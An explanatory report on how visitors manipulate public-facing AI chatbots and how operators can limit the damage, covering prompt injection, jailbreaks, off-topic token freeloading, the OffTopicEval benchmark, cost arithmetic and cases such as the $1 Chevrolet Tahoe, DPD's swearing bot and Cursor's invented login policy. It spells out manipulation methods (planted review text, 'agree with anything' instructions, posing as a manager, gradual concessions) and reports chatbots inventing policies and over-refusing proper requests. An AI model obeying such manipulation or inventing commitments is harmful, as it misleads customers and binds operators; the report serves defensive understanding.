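# Manipulation of public-facing AI chatbots, and the controls for deploying them

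## What a public chatbot consists of and who tries to manipulate it

A public-facing AI chatbot is a chat window on a website or in an app that answers visitors with text from a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Shops, airports, universities and local governments run them. The organisation that deploys the chatbot and is responsible for it is the *operator*. Few operators train their own model. Most rent one from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, then add their own instructions, documents and connections to their order or customer systems.

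Anyone who can open the page can type to the chatbot, and some people use it to get things the operator never meant to give, from free programming help to another customer's records. How far they succeed depends largely on the system behind the chatbot.

### One message through a shoe shop's chatbot

A customer of a fictional online shoe shop opens the chat window and types, "Where is my order, and can I send the boots back if they pinch?"

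The chat window runs in the customer's browser and sends the question in a network request. The customer controls everything in that request, including fields that the page fills in but never displays. The shop therefore has to treat the whole request as unverified.

A server receives the visitor's message. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made add-ons for websites, in use on more than 10,000 sites. With some plugins, the website's own server calls the model provider directly. With others, the plugin's vendor runs a server in between and charges a fee. Either way, the server is trusted because only the site's owner and its suppliers can change the code on it.

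The server adds the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which visitors normally do not see. The shoe shop's prompt might tell the model to help with footwear, orders and returns and to decline everything else. Only the shop can edit the prompt, but keeping it secret is harder. Kaya and colleagues extracted system prompts from 219 live chatbots. Of those prompts, 97% told the model to turn away questions outside its scope.

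The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request must include the conversation so far. Careful developers store that history on the server. Some chatbot software leaves it in the browser and accepts whatever version the browser sends back, which lets a visitor alter the record of the chatbot's earlier replies.

The next component is *retrieval*, a search tool that fetches passages matching the question from documents or web pages and adds them to what the model reads. The shop writes its own returns policy, but a product page often includes customer reviews too. The page-collecting tools that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly stripped out the layout and kept all the visible text, whoever had written it. A customer can therefore get text to the model by posting a review, without using the chat window.

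The model belongs to the provider, and neither the shop nor the customer can alter it. But its output depends on everything in the request, so the output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text in that request.

To answer the first half of the question, the model needs the order's status, so the shop has given it a *tool*, a function the model can call. The model writes a look-up request containing an order number, and the server runs it and returns the result as more text. Unlike the database, the order number is untrusted, because it came from the visitor through the model. Before running the look-up, the server has to establish who the visitor is (*authentication*) and decide which orders that person may see (*authorisation*). If the server leaves either job to the model, a stranger's text can influence the decision.

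The finished reply may pass through a *filter*, a separate check that uses rules or another model to screen what enters or leaves the chatbot. The reply then returns to the browser, where it appears under the shop's name.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Software marks each part of this bundle with a *message role*, a label that indicates how much authority the text has. OpenAI (2024) listed five roles: platform (OpenAI's own messages), developer (the company that builds the application, formerly "system"), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command from provider to developer to user, in which the model should follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. Text from tools and attachments has no authority of its own. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the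 2024 version, quotes a default rule that the model must treat any instructions in such text as information, so it should not obey a command contained in a shoe review.

OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document intends. The difficulty lies in how the models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending their own commands and the form's contents separately, so that the database can never execute the contents. A language model has no such separation because it receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and the role labels are tokens in that same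 sequence. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the boundary between roles in models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from that activity. Because the wording stayed constant, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked messages written by real users as tool output. The style of the text outweighed its label in all four models tested, with the classifier giving the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role a probability below 20%.

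The measure also tracked whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to leak a file by planting text in a web page. The success rate was 2% when the planted text registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

Those four models are mid-sized, and larger commercial models may distinguish roles more clearly. When Kaya and colleagues tested 11 commercial models from 2024 and 2025, adversarial instructions generally worked less often under the user role than under the system or assistant role. Role labels therefore affect how often attacks succeed, but they provide much less protection than the fix for SQL injection did.

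### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model act against the operator's instructions. Kaya and colleagues define it by the three parties involved: a trusted model provider, a trusted operator, and an untrusted person.

In *direct* injection, the visitor is the untrusted party. For example, a visitor tells the shoe shop's chatbot that its job is now to write software, and the chatbot starts doing so. The request can be harmless and still count as injection, because the shop had ruled it out.

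In *indirect* injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the chatbot reads. Someone posts a review of the boots that contains an instruction to the chatbot, and the shop's software collects the review with the rest of the page. When another customer later asks whether the boots run small, the reviewer's instruction influences the answer. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it.

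Without planting any text, Kaya and colleagues measured how many shops leave this channel open. They picked 100 e-commerce sites that used the most popular plugin, found 36 that displayed customer reviews on product pages, and asked those chatbots about complaints in the reviews. Thirteen answered with specifics. Strangers' text therefore reaches the model on those sites, but this test doesn't show whether an instruction in that text would have worked. The true share is probably higher than 13%, since the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several declined to discuss customers at all.

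A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a model break its provider's safety rules, whatever the operator's instructions. It involves only two parties, the provider and the user. OpenAI calls such rules hard rules, which neither operators nor users may override, and gives the example of a request for help making a bomb. A visitor who extracts bomb-making advice from the shoe shop's chatbot has jailbroken the model, even if the shop never forbade the subject.

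The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, draws the line differently. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and also counts direct injections that a user triggers by accident. Classifying attacks by the number of parties involved is more useful to an operator because it shows who can fix each problem. For example, the provider can retrain a model to refuse bomb-making requests, but only a shoe shop knows that its chatbot shouldn't write Python code.

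### Who tries, and for what

A lot of misuse doesn't involve injection. A reporter for The Information asked the website chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20. It recommended two to three bottles, then answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. Bored customers do much the same to amuse themselves or to get a screenshot worth posting.

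Other visitors want free computing power. The operator pays for every answer, and a model that can answer questions about products can usually write code too. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens* recounts how users discovered that Pepper, the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would do programming tasks, and how a technologist named Rob Dezendorf then connected it to an open-source coding tool. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, names Home Depot, Sephora, Nordstrom and IKEA among the project's next targets. Dezendorf made his tool as a joke, although it worked, but Kaya and colleagues point to criminals who hijack cloud-hosted models and resell the access.

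Fraudsters want things they can turn into money, such as a delivery address, a refund or control of an account, and they use the conversation only to reach the tools behind the chatbot. People who plant text for indirect injection have more varied aims. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched stored copies of public web pages for such text and found pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, attempts to keep AI agents away and some real attacks. That search covered the open web, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone targets a shop's chatbot through its reviews.

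Security researchers want to find a flaw before somebody exploits it, and usually to publish it. Kaya and colleagues put their contact details in every request, offered sites a way to opt out and reported the flaws they found. The maker of the most widely used plugin then fixed the plugin's worst flaw. Without identifying details in the requests, a researcher's probes can look identical to a thief's in the logs. An operator can also commission *red-teaming*, an authorized attack on its own system to find weaknesses.

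### What can go wrong, from nuisance to serious harm

| Outcome | In the shoe shop | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic use | The chatbot writes a visitor's Python homework | A general-purpose model |
| Embarrassing or costly statements | It insults a rival brand, or promises a refund the policy excludes | A reply in the shop's name |
| Disclosed instructions | It recites the system prompt, including an unpublished discount rule | Confidential matter in the prompt |
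| Other people's data | It reads out a stranger's address and order | A look-up that accepts any order number |
| Changed accounts | It replaces the email address on someone else's account | A tool that edits accounts without checking who is asking |

*Off-topic use* means getting the chatbot to do harmless work outside its purpose. The order of the middle rows is approximate. Kaya and colleagues judged 76% of the system prompts they extracted to be minor, non-sensitive variations on stock templates, so a typical leak does the operator little harm, and a promise the shop has to honour could easily do more. The bottom two rows, which include the takeovers of Instagram accounts, are worse because the victims are customers who took no part in the conversation.

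The right-hand column matters more than the visitor's skill. Suppose a visitor asks for someone else's order. If the shop has given the chatbot no order look-up, no prompt can retrieve the order. If the look-up accepts any order number, the visitor only has to give a different one. If the server limits the look-up to the logged-in customer's orders, no prompt can make it return anyone else's.

Security engineers call the middle case a *confused deputy*: a program with wide permissions that is manipulated into using them for someone who lacks them. David C argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that designers should assume an attacker could do anything that direct access to the chatbot's tools would allow.

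In one experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave a simulated shop chatbot a tool for posting notices to a staff channel, then tried to make it post a link of the attacker's choosing to a company-wide channel. Stricter system prompts did not prevent this, and in some cases the attack succeeded more often with them. The tool accepted any channel name the model supplied. If the code had always posted to the staff channel, the tool could not have sent the link to the whole company, whatever the model or prompt.

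Limiting reach doesn't help with the first two rows of the table, because any chatbot can write something wrong. Protection in those cases depends mostly on the model's training and the operator's instructions.

Practitioners rank the risks similarly. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three for 2026 as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and "excessive agency", which broadly means giving a system more power to act than its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that prompt injection has ranked first for three years despite relatively few recorded incidents, so its rank seems to reflect the harm it could cause more than the harm recorded so far.

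### What differs from an assistant for staff

Many companies run a similar model with similar tools behind a staff login. The login tells the operator who is typing, so the operator can give the assistant only the access that person has and can discipline anyone who abuses it. A visitor to the shoe shop's chatbot may have no account, and if the shop blocks them, they can often come back as a new visitor.

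That makes it easy to keep trying. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A trick that works one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of working within a hundred tries, and a better than 99% chance within five hundred. Real attackers adjust after each refusal, so their odds are probably better than this. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. A low failure rate in testing is therefore less reassuring for a public chatbot than for one used only by identified employees.

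An odd answer to a visitor is also a public statement by the company, unlike an odd answer to an employee. The Information reports that when someone led the chatbot on Gap's website into talking about sex toys and Nazi Germany, the supplier, Sierra, blamed a "bad actor" and apologised to Gap. Sierra's software had produced the answers, but visitors would have read them on Gap.com.

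## Off-topic requests and free use of the company's model

A shoe shop's chatbot can write Python because it runs on a general-purpose model. The provider trained that model on text from across the internet, including program code, and rents it to banks, shoe shops and software companies. The shop adds a system prompt, which is text at the start of each request. In CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, calls such a prompt "the AI equivalent of a velvet rope". It makes answers about boots more likely and answers about programming less likely, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to program.

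The shop needs that general ability because customers word their questions in ways nobody planned for. It lets the model give a useful answer to three rambling sentences about a boot that rubs on one heel, but it also lets the model write a sorting function when asked. Fast Company uses the term "capability leak" for cases where a visitor gets past the operator's instructions to the general-purpose model underneath.

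Older chatbots matched each question to a prewritten reply, so no wording could get code out of them unless the replies contained code. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, suggests a partial return to this restricted approach, using small language models that each cover one subject, such as a consumer-goods company's ingredients, and run on servers the company controls. She also calls this the most expensive option.

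### How well models keep to their job

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well chatbots follow instructions to stick to a narrow job, using 21 purpose-built chatbots, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and an HR helper. Each chatbot's system prompt listed what to answer and what to refuse, gave rules for resisting prompt injection and included a standard reply for out-of-scope requests. These prompts were much more detailed than the one-line "helpful customer service agent" prompt that Kale has in mind.

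ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 proper requests per chatbot, and three people checked them. The plain off-topic requests were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. For the disguised requests, a Llama model rewrote those exam questions to look like part of the chatbot's job while keeping the same answer. An algebra problem for the HR helper might become a question about staff rotas. A second model compared the two versions and rated almost 99% as keeping the original content. Including translations into Chinese and Hindi, each model received more than 220,000 requests.

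The score combines two rates. *A* is the percentage of proper requests that the chatbot accepts. *R* is the percentage of off-topic requests that it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. The score is their harmonic mean:

2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a chatbot that refuses everything scores 0 rather than the 50 an ordinary average would give it. Llama-3.3 accepted 99.6% of proper requests but refused only 69.7% of plain off-topic requests and 4.2% of disguised ones, so its *R* is 37.0 and its score is 53.9.

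The table gives English results for six commercial models and for the larger model in each of six open-weight families, whose files anyone can download and run. All figures except the score are percentages.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
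| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
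| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

The average score for the larger and smaller model in each open family was about 71 for Qwen, 68 for GPT-OSS, 65 for Mistral, 59 for Phi, 52 for Gemma and 39 for Llama-3.

Disguising the requests made the biggest difference. On average, the large Llama, Qwen and Gemma models failed to refuse 12% of plain off-topic requests and 83% of disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for disguised requests, but its table shows that this is the increase in percentage points.) Disguise barely affected two flagship commercial models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

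The same companies' cheaper models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused barely a third of disguised requests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to refuse 92% of the plain exam questions. GPT-4o mini was good at refusing off-topic requests but also refused a third of the proper ones. An operator that picks a small model to save money may therefore get one that answers more off-topic requests or refuses customers' proper ones.

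Lei and colleagues conclude that models stray more when they reason in writing before answering, but the evidence is mixed. Across the seven sizes of Qwen-3 that they tested with and without reasoning, the average score was 44 with it and 55 without. But two of the seven did much better with reasoning. One of them, the 30B version, rose from 65 to 89, the highest score of any open-weight model in the test.

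Answering one off-topic request also made the models less likely to refuse the next. The team gave the HR helper a disguised request that the model had previously answered, then sent another off-topic request in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain requests and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain requests, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. This is probably because the earlier answer stays in the conversation history and serves as an example for later responses.

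Exam questions only stand in for the code and recipes that visitors want. Lei and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't make a model safe, and they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding request by disguising it further. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and there appear to be no published scores for models released in 2026. Current flagships probably do at least as well as Claude Opus 4.1, but the results for the cheaper models are less reassuring.

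### Two additions to the visitor's message

Lei and colleagues also tried two short instructions that an operator's server can append to each visitor's message. P-ground tells the model to forget the text above, return to the system prompt and then respond. Q-ground tells it to rewrite the request in its shortest form, which should remove any wording that disguises it, and respond to that version.

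P-ground produced the largest gains, raising Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95 and Qwen-3 (30B)'s from 65 to 92. Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised requests, up from 4%, and its acceptance of proper requests barely fell. GPT-5 had less room to improve and rose from 89 to 92 with either addition.

The paper's claim that the additions strengthen refusals without much loss of helpfulness isn't true for several models. With P-ground, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised requests but accepted only 57% of proper ones, down from 97%, and its score fell from 80 to 71. Gemma-3 (27B) ended up accepting 37% of proper requests. Mistral (24B) improved in English, but its score fell from 84 to 47 in Chinese and from 79 to 31 in Hindi.

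Q-ground usually did less harm. It raised Phi-4's score from 72 to 89 and Flash-Lite's from 80 to 84, although Flash-Lite still lost 15 percentage points on proper requests and Gemma's score fell. An operator can add either instruction in minutes but needs to test the result on its own model, in every language its customers use.

### Which public cases hold up

Anyone can edit a chat screenshot, and wide sharing doesn't show that the conversation took place. The other evidence for the well-known cases varies greatly.

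Amazon's case is the best documented. Visitors posted examples of an Amazon chatbot writing code for the Fibonacci sequence and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO.com replicated the misuse. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) adds an example from Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus still going off topic in March 2026. CIO.com attributes the behavior to a customer service bot, but CX Foundation attributes it to Rufus.

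Other details about Rufus are less certain. According to Fast Company, Reddit users worked out that it ran on Anthropic's Claude behind a simple keyword filter, and claimed they could get around it. Fast Company also reports that researchers saw Rufus refuse to help find a basic item of clothing and then list places to get dangerous chemicals. Listing those places is closer to a jailbreak than to off-topic use. The refusal is the opposite failure, turning down an on-topic request, which *A* measures in OffTopicEval.

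Gap's case is also well supported, because its supplier, Sierra, would have had little reason to apologise for a fake. It is evidence that the chatbot went off topic, but not that anyone got free work from it. The Information also tested the chatbot of AutoRabit, a company that helps developers manage code. When asked about magic mushrooms, the chatbot recommended a smaller dose for first-time users.

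The Chipotle case is in dispute. In March 2026, Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket, posted on LinkedIn what appeared to be an exchange in which Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, answered coding questions. CX Foundation reported the exchange as fact and said Chipotle had since fixed the problem. The same article lists Docket among the companies whose products test chatbots, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the story.

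Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans told CIO.com that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". If Pepper works from a script, it could not have written the code in the screenshot. But Evans didn't reply when CIO.com asked what Pepper does use.

Two months later, Gizmodo reported that a developer named Maksim Soltan had worked out how the chat window communicated with Pepper's server. He published software that let other programs use Pepper as a language model, and his work inspired Rob Dezendorf's coding tool. Chipotle then changed Pepper to block such tools, according to Gizmodo.

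Published software is better evidence than a screenshot because strangers can run it. But the claim that these tools worked rests on their makers' accounts, since Gizmodo reports no test of its own and no comment from Chipotle. Gizmodo also describes Pepper's software, Amelia, as an automated conversation algorithm and contrasts it with newer chatbots that run on ChatGPT. It is unclear whether Chipotle's version of Amelia includes a generative model.

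The McDonald's case has the weakest evidence. In April 2026, posts claimed that the company's support chatbot would debug Python, and one of them advised readers to stop paying for Claude. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A single unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. The company was investigating itself, but no independent replication of the exploit is known.

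### What the free work costs

Providers charge by the token, with one price for input and a higher one for output. Suppose the shoe shop pays $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A coding request that sends the model 3,000 tokens, including the system prompt and retrieved passages, and gets 2,000 back costs

3,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.006 + $0.020 = $0.026

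or 2.6 cents. Ten thousand automated requests of this size cost $260.

Kale estimates that an ordinary support exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000, so the coding request costs about ten times as much. His count seems to leave out the system prompt and retrieved passages, which the shop pays for with every question. If an ordinary question also sends 3,000 tokens and gets 200 back, it costs 0.8 cents, and the coding request costs a little over three times as much.

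The multiplier determines how much a few off-topic users add to the bill. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CIO.com that if 5–8% of traffic is off-purpose or highly complex, it can consume a quarter or more of total spending. At ten times the ordinary cost, 5% of requests would account for about 34% of the bill. At three times the cost, as in the shoe shop example, they would account for about 15%, or $130 of an $890 bill for a month with 100,000 requests. The 5% is hypothetical, and none of the analysts gives a measured share.

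Long conversations cost more than these single requests suggest, because every request includes the conversation so far. If each turn adds *t* tokens, the first request contains about *t* tokens, the second 2*t* and the *n*th *nt*. Over *n* turns the total input is about

*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

At 2,500 tokens per turn, a 40-turn programming session uses about 2.05 million input tokens, which cost $4.10. If the chatbot didn't resend the conversation history with each turn, the session would use 100,000 input tokens and cost 20 cents. Doubling the session to 80 turns roughly quadruples the input cost, to $16.20. Some providers charge less for input they have recently processed, which reduces the bill, but it still grows faster than the number of turns. A chatbot that keeps only the last few turns avoids most of this growth.

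Someone may also send requests purely to run up the bill, an attack called "denial of wallet". A script that sent the 2.6-cent request once a second would cost the shop about $2,250 a day. A person typing into the chat window could not come close to that, but tools like Soltan's let a program send the requests.

### Whether it is worth blocking

Free use raises a company's bills and distorts the figures it uses to judge its chatbot, and both are reasons to block it. Gogia says that most companies track conversations, total tokens and total cost, but very few can separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of irrelevant work. The extra cost builds up gradually, so it rarely sets off an alert. A programmer's 40-turn session could even look like one from an unusually engaged customer.

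Some see off-topic answers as a sign of more serious problems. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group expects an attacker who gets free code to wonder what else the chatbot will do. Lei and colleagues go further and argue that a chatbot which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". That is a fair judgement of the system prompt, but it overstates the danger to customers' data, which depends on what the chatbot's tools can access.

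St-Maurice nevertheless doubts that many people will bother, because they can use ChatGPT for free. Kale replies that users of free chatbots soon reach usage limits, while company chatbots often have no limits and run more capable models. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, doubts that the bills will hurt large organisations, because he thinks most have flat-rate contracts or run their own models. A small shop that pays by the token would be charged for the extra use.

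The Computerworld opinion piece *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) makes the fullest case for tolerating off-topic requests. In its example, a customer who has booked a restaurant table for 12 pastes in a detailed description of everyone's dietary needs and asks the chatbot to check them against every ingredient on the menu. This could use more tokens than a Python exercise, but it is a request the restaurant wants its chatbot to handle. A tight limit on tokens per answer would block it, while a freeloader could get round the limit by splitting a task into smaller parts. The piece concludes that losing some tokens to coding and recipe requests is worth it to win customers.

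OffTopicEval's results support this argument more than its scoring does. The score gives equal weight to accepting proper requests and refusing improper ones, but most of a shop's visitors have proper requests. Mistral (24B) scores higher than Qwen-3 (235B) even though it refuses 27% of proper requests and Qwen-3 refuses 1%. A shop would nearly always be better off with Qwen-3.

The prompt additions have the same problem. Suppose 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly requests are off topic and the chatbot runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At the rates Lei and colleagues measured, adding P-ground would turn away about 38,000 more on-topic requests to stop at most 5,000 off-topic ones, which cost $130 at the prices above. If the shop makes $20 on a pair of boots, losing one sale costs as much as answering 770 coding requests.

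Operators can't expect much help from the courts. Legal experts told Gizmodo that using Pepper this way was highly unlikely to break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers, because the chatbot is free and open to the public. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

Chipotle could sue over its terms of use, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, says damages would be hard to quantify. She sees more legal risk in Dezendorf's published instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots, because they are evidence of intent. Dezendorf called the project "definitely not legal".

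Occasional off-topic questions cost most shops too little to justify a filter that turns customers away. Automated use is worth limiting, and doing so doesn't require deciding what counts as on topic. Baeke (2026), in *Adding a low-cost chat assistant to my blog*, describes a chatbot that answers questions about his posts for about $0.0003 per question. Before a question reaches any model, the server checks for bots and enforces daily limits of 30 questions per visitor and 500 for the whole site. At his typical cost, visitors can cost him at most about 15 cents a day.

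## Embarrassing statements and promises the company never approved

A daily limit on questions caps how much a shop spends on visitors' tokens, but it doesn't restrict what the chatbot writes. One reply offering 80% off a large order could cost the shoe shop more than it would lose in a month to visitors using the chatbot for free coding.

### How a visitor steers a reply

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website. Chris White, a software engineer, got it to write a Python script and posted the screenshots, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). Other people then tried requests of their own, and one of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

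A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, quotes Bakke's first instruction, which told the chatbot that its objective was to agree with anything the customer said. He also told it to end every reply with a phrase declaring the reply a legally binding offer, and then he asked for the car. Bakke had supplied most of the chatbot's answer, but it appeared under the dealer's name.

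Visitors can also manipulate a chatbot by lying about who they are. The dealer added a new safeguard after Bakke's post, and The Decoder reports that another visitor got around it by posing as a manager. The model had no evidence for this claim beyond the visitor's own message.

Once the closing phrase is in the conversation, the model tends to add it to every later reply, including one that names a price. The request for the phrase looks like a harmless instruction about formatting.

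Visitors also use one concession to get another. A chatbot that has granted one request is more likely to grant a similar one, as Lei and colleagues found with off-topic requests. At the Chevrolet dealer, Colin Fraser bargained a car down to $17,300, and the chatbot added a luxury weekend at a resort and a car cover with his initials.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, took a similarly gradual approach with the parcel company DPD's chatbot. He was looking for a missing parcel, and the chatbot had failed to connect him with a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) recounts in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that Beauchamp asked for a joke and then a poem, and the chatbot wrote one about a useless chatbot named DPD. It told him it wasn't allowed to swear, but did so when he pressed it. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the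 DPD AI chatbot to swear* adds that the chatbot recommended better delivery firms.

More than a million people saw Beauchamp's post within 24 hours, according to JOE. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. It gave no details, so it's unclear whether the same requests would have worked before the update.

Screenshots of successes don't show how often these methods fail. Aharon Horwitz, whose company Fullpath supplied the Chevrolet chatbot, told Business Insider that people had been "at it for hours" and that most attempts failed. He had a product to defend, but the reporter looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes similar attempts at Ford dealers, which failed. All of these attempts involved models from 2023, and there seem to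 be no published success rates for persuading current chatbots to give discounts.

### An 80% discount in 2026

In the most detailed recent case, a customer got a small British business's chatbot to offer an 80% discount. The owner asked for legal advice on Reddit in February 2026.

The chatbot had been answering basic questions outside office hours for more than six months, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026). The customer spent an hour with it. He started by testing its arithmetic, praised the results, and moved on to percentage discounts on a hypothetical order. The chatbot then produced a code for 25% off, which he bargained up to 80%.

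The code didn't exist in the shop's system. When the system rejected it, the customer paid a deposit on the order and typed the code into the comments, according to Hinojosa's legal commentary *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The order came to more than £8,000, and the owner expected to lose thousands on materials alone. He cancelled it and returned the money. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* quotes him as writing that the customer then gave him three days to honour the order or face a small-claims case.

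All three accounts rely on the same anonymous post, so they amount to one unverified source. The method is plausible, though, because it combines a harmless opening with a series of small concessions. No report shows whether the customer went to court.

### When the customer did nothing to mislead the chatbot

Chatbots also make false promises in reply to ordinary questions. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned one such promise. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, on the day his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction and was turned down.

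Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care,
- its statement was untrue or misleading,
- it made the statement negligently,
- he reasonably relied on it, and
- he lost money as a result.

Rivers found that the duty arose because the airline was selling Moffatt a service. An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, but didn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site over another or check each against the other. Rivers therefore found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing the fare would be full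 price.

Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

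Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for the flights. Rivers calculated that they would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference, C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model.

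In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched devices. Those who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", who said this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was a chatbot, the policy didn't exist, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologised publicly. He said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and was now labelling AI replies, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

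In 2026, Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his car back to a BMW dealer in Toronto, and "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79. A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the real offer was C$20,000. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on reporting by the broadcaster CBC, says an employee's miscommunication led the chatbot to present the amount left on Giacomelli's loan as the dealer's offer. The dealer honoured the higher figure after CBC contacted it.

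Detecting manipulation would not have helped in any of these cases, because there was none to detect.

### Whether a promise extracted on purpose binds the company

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as holding businesses financially responsible for policies that their chatbots invent. *Moffatt* supports that view when a customer asks an honest question, but someone who sets out to extract a promise has a weaker claim.

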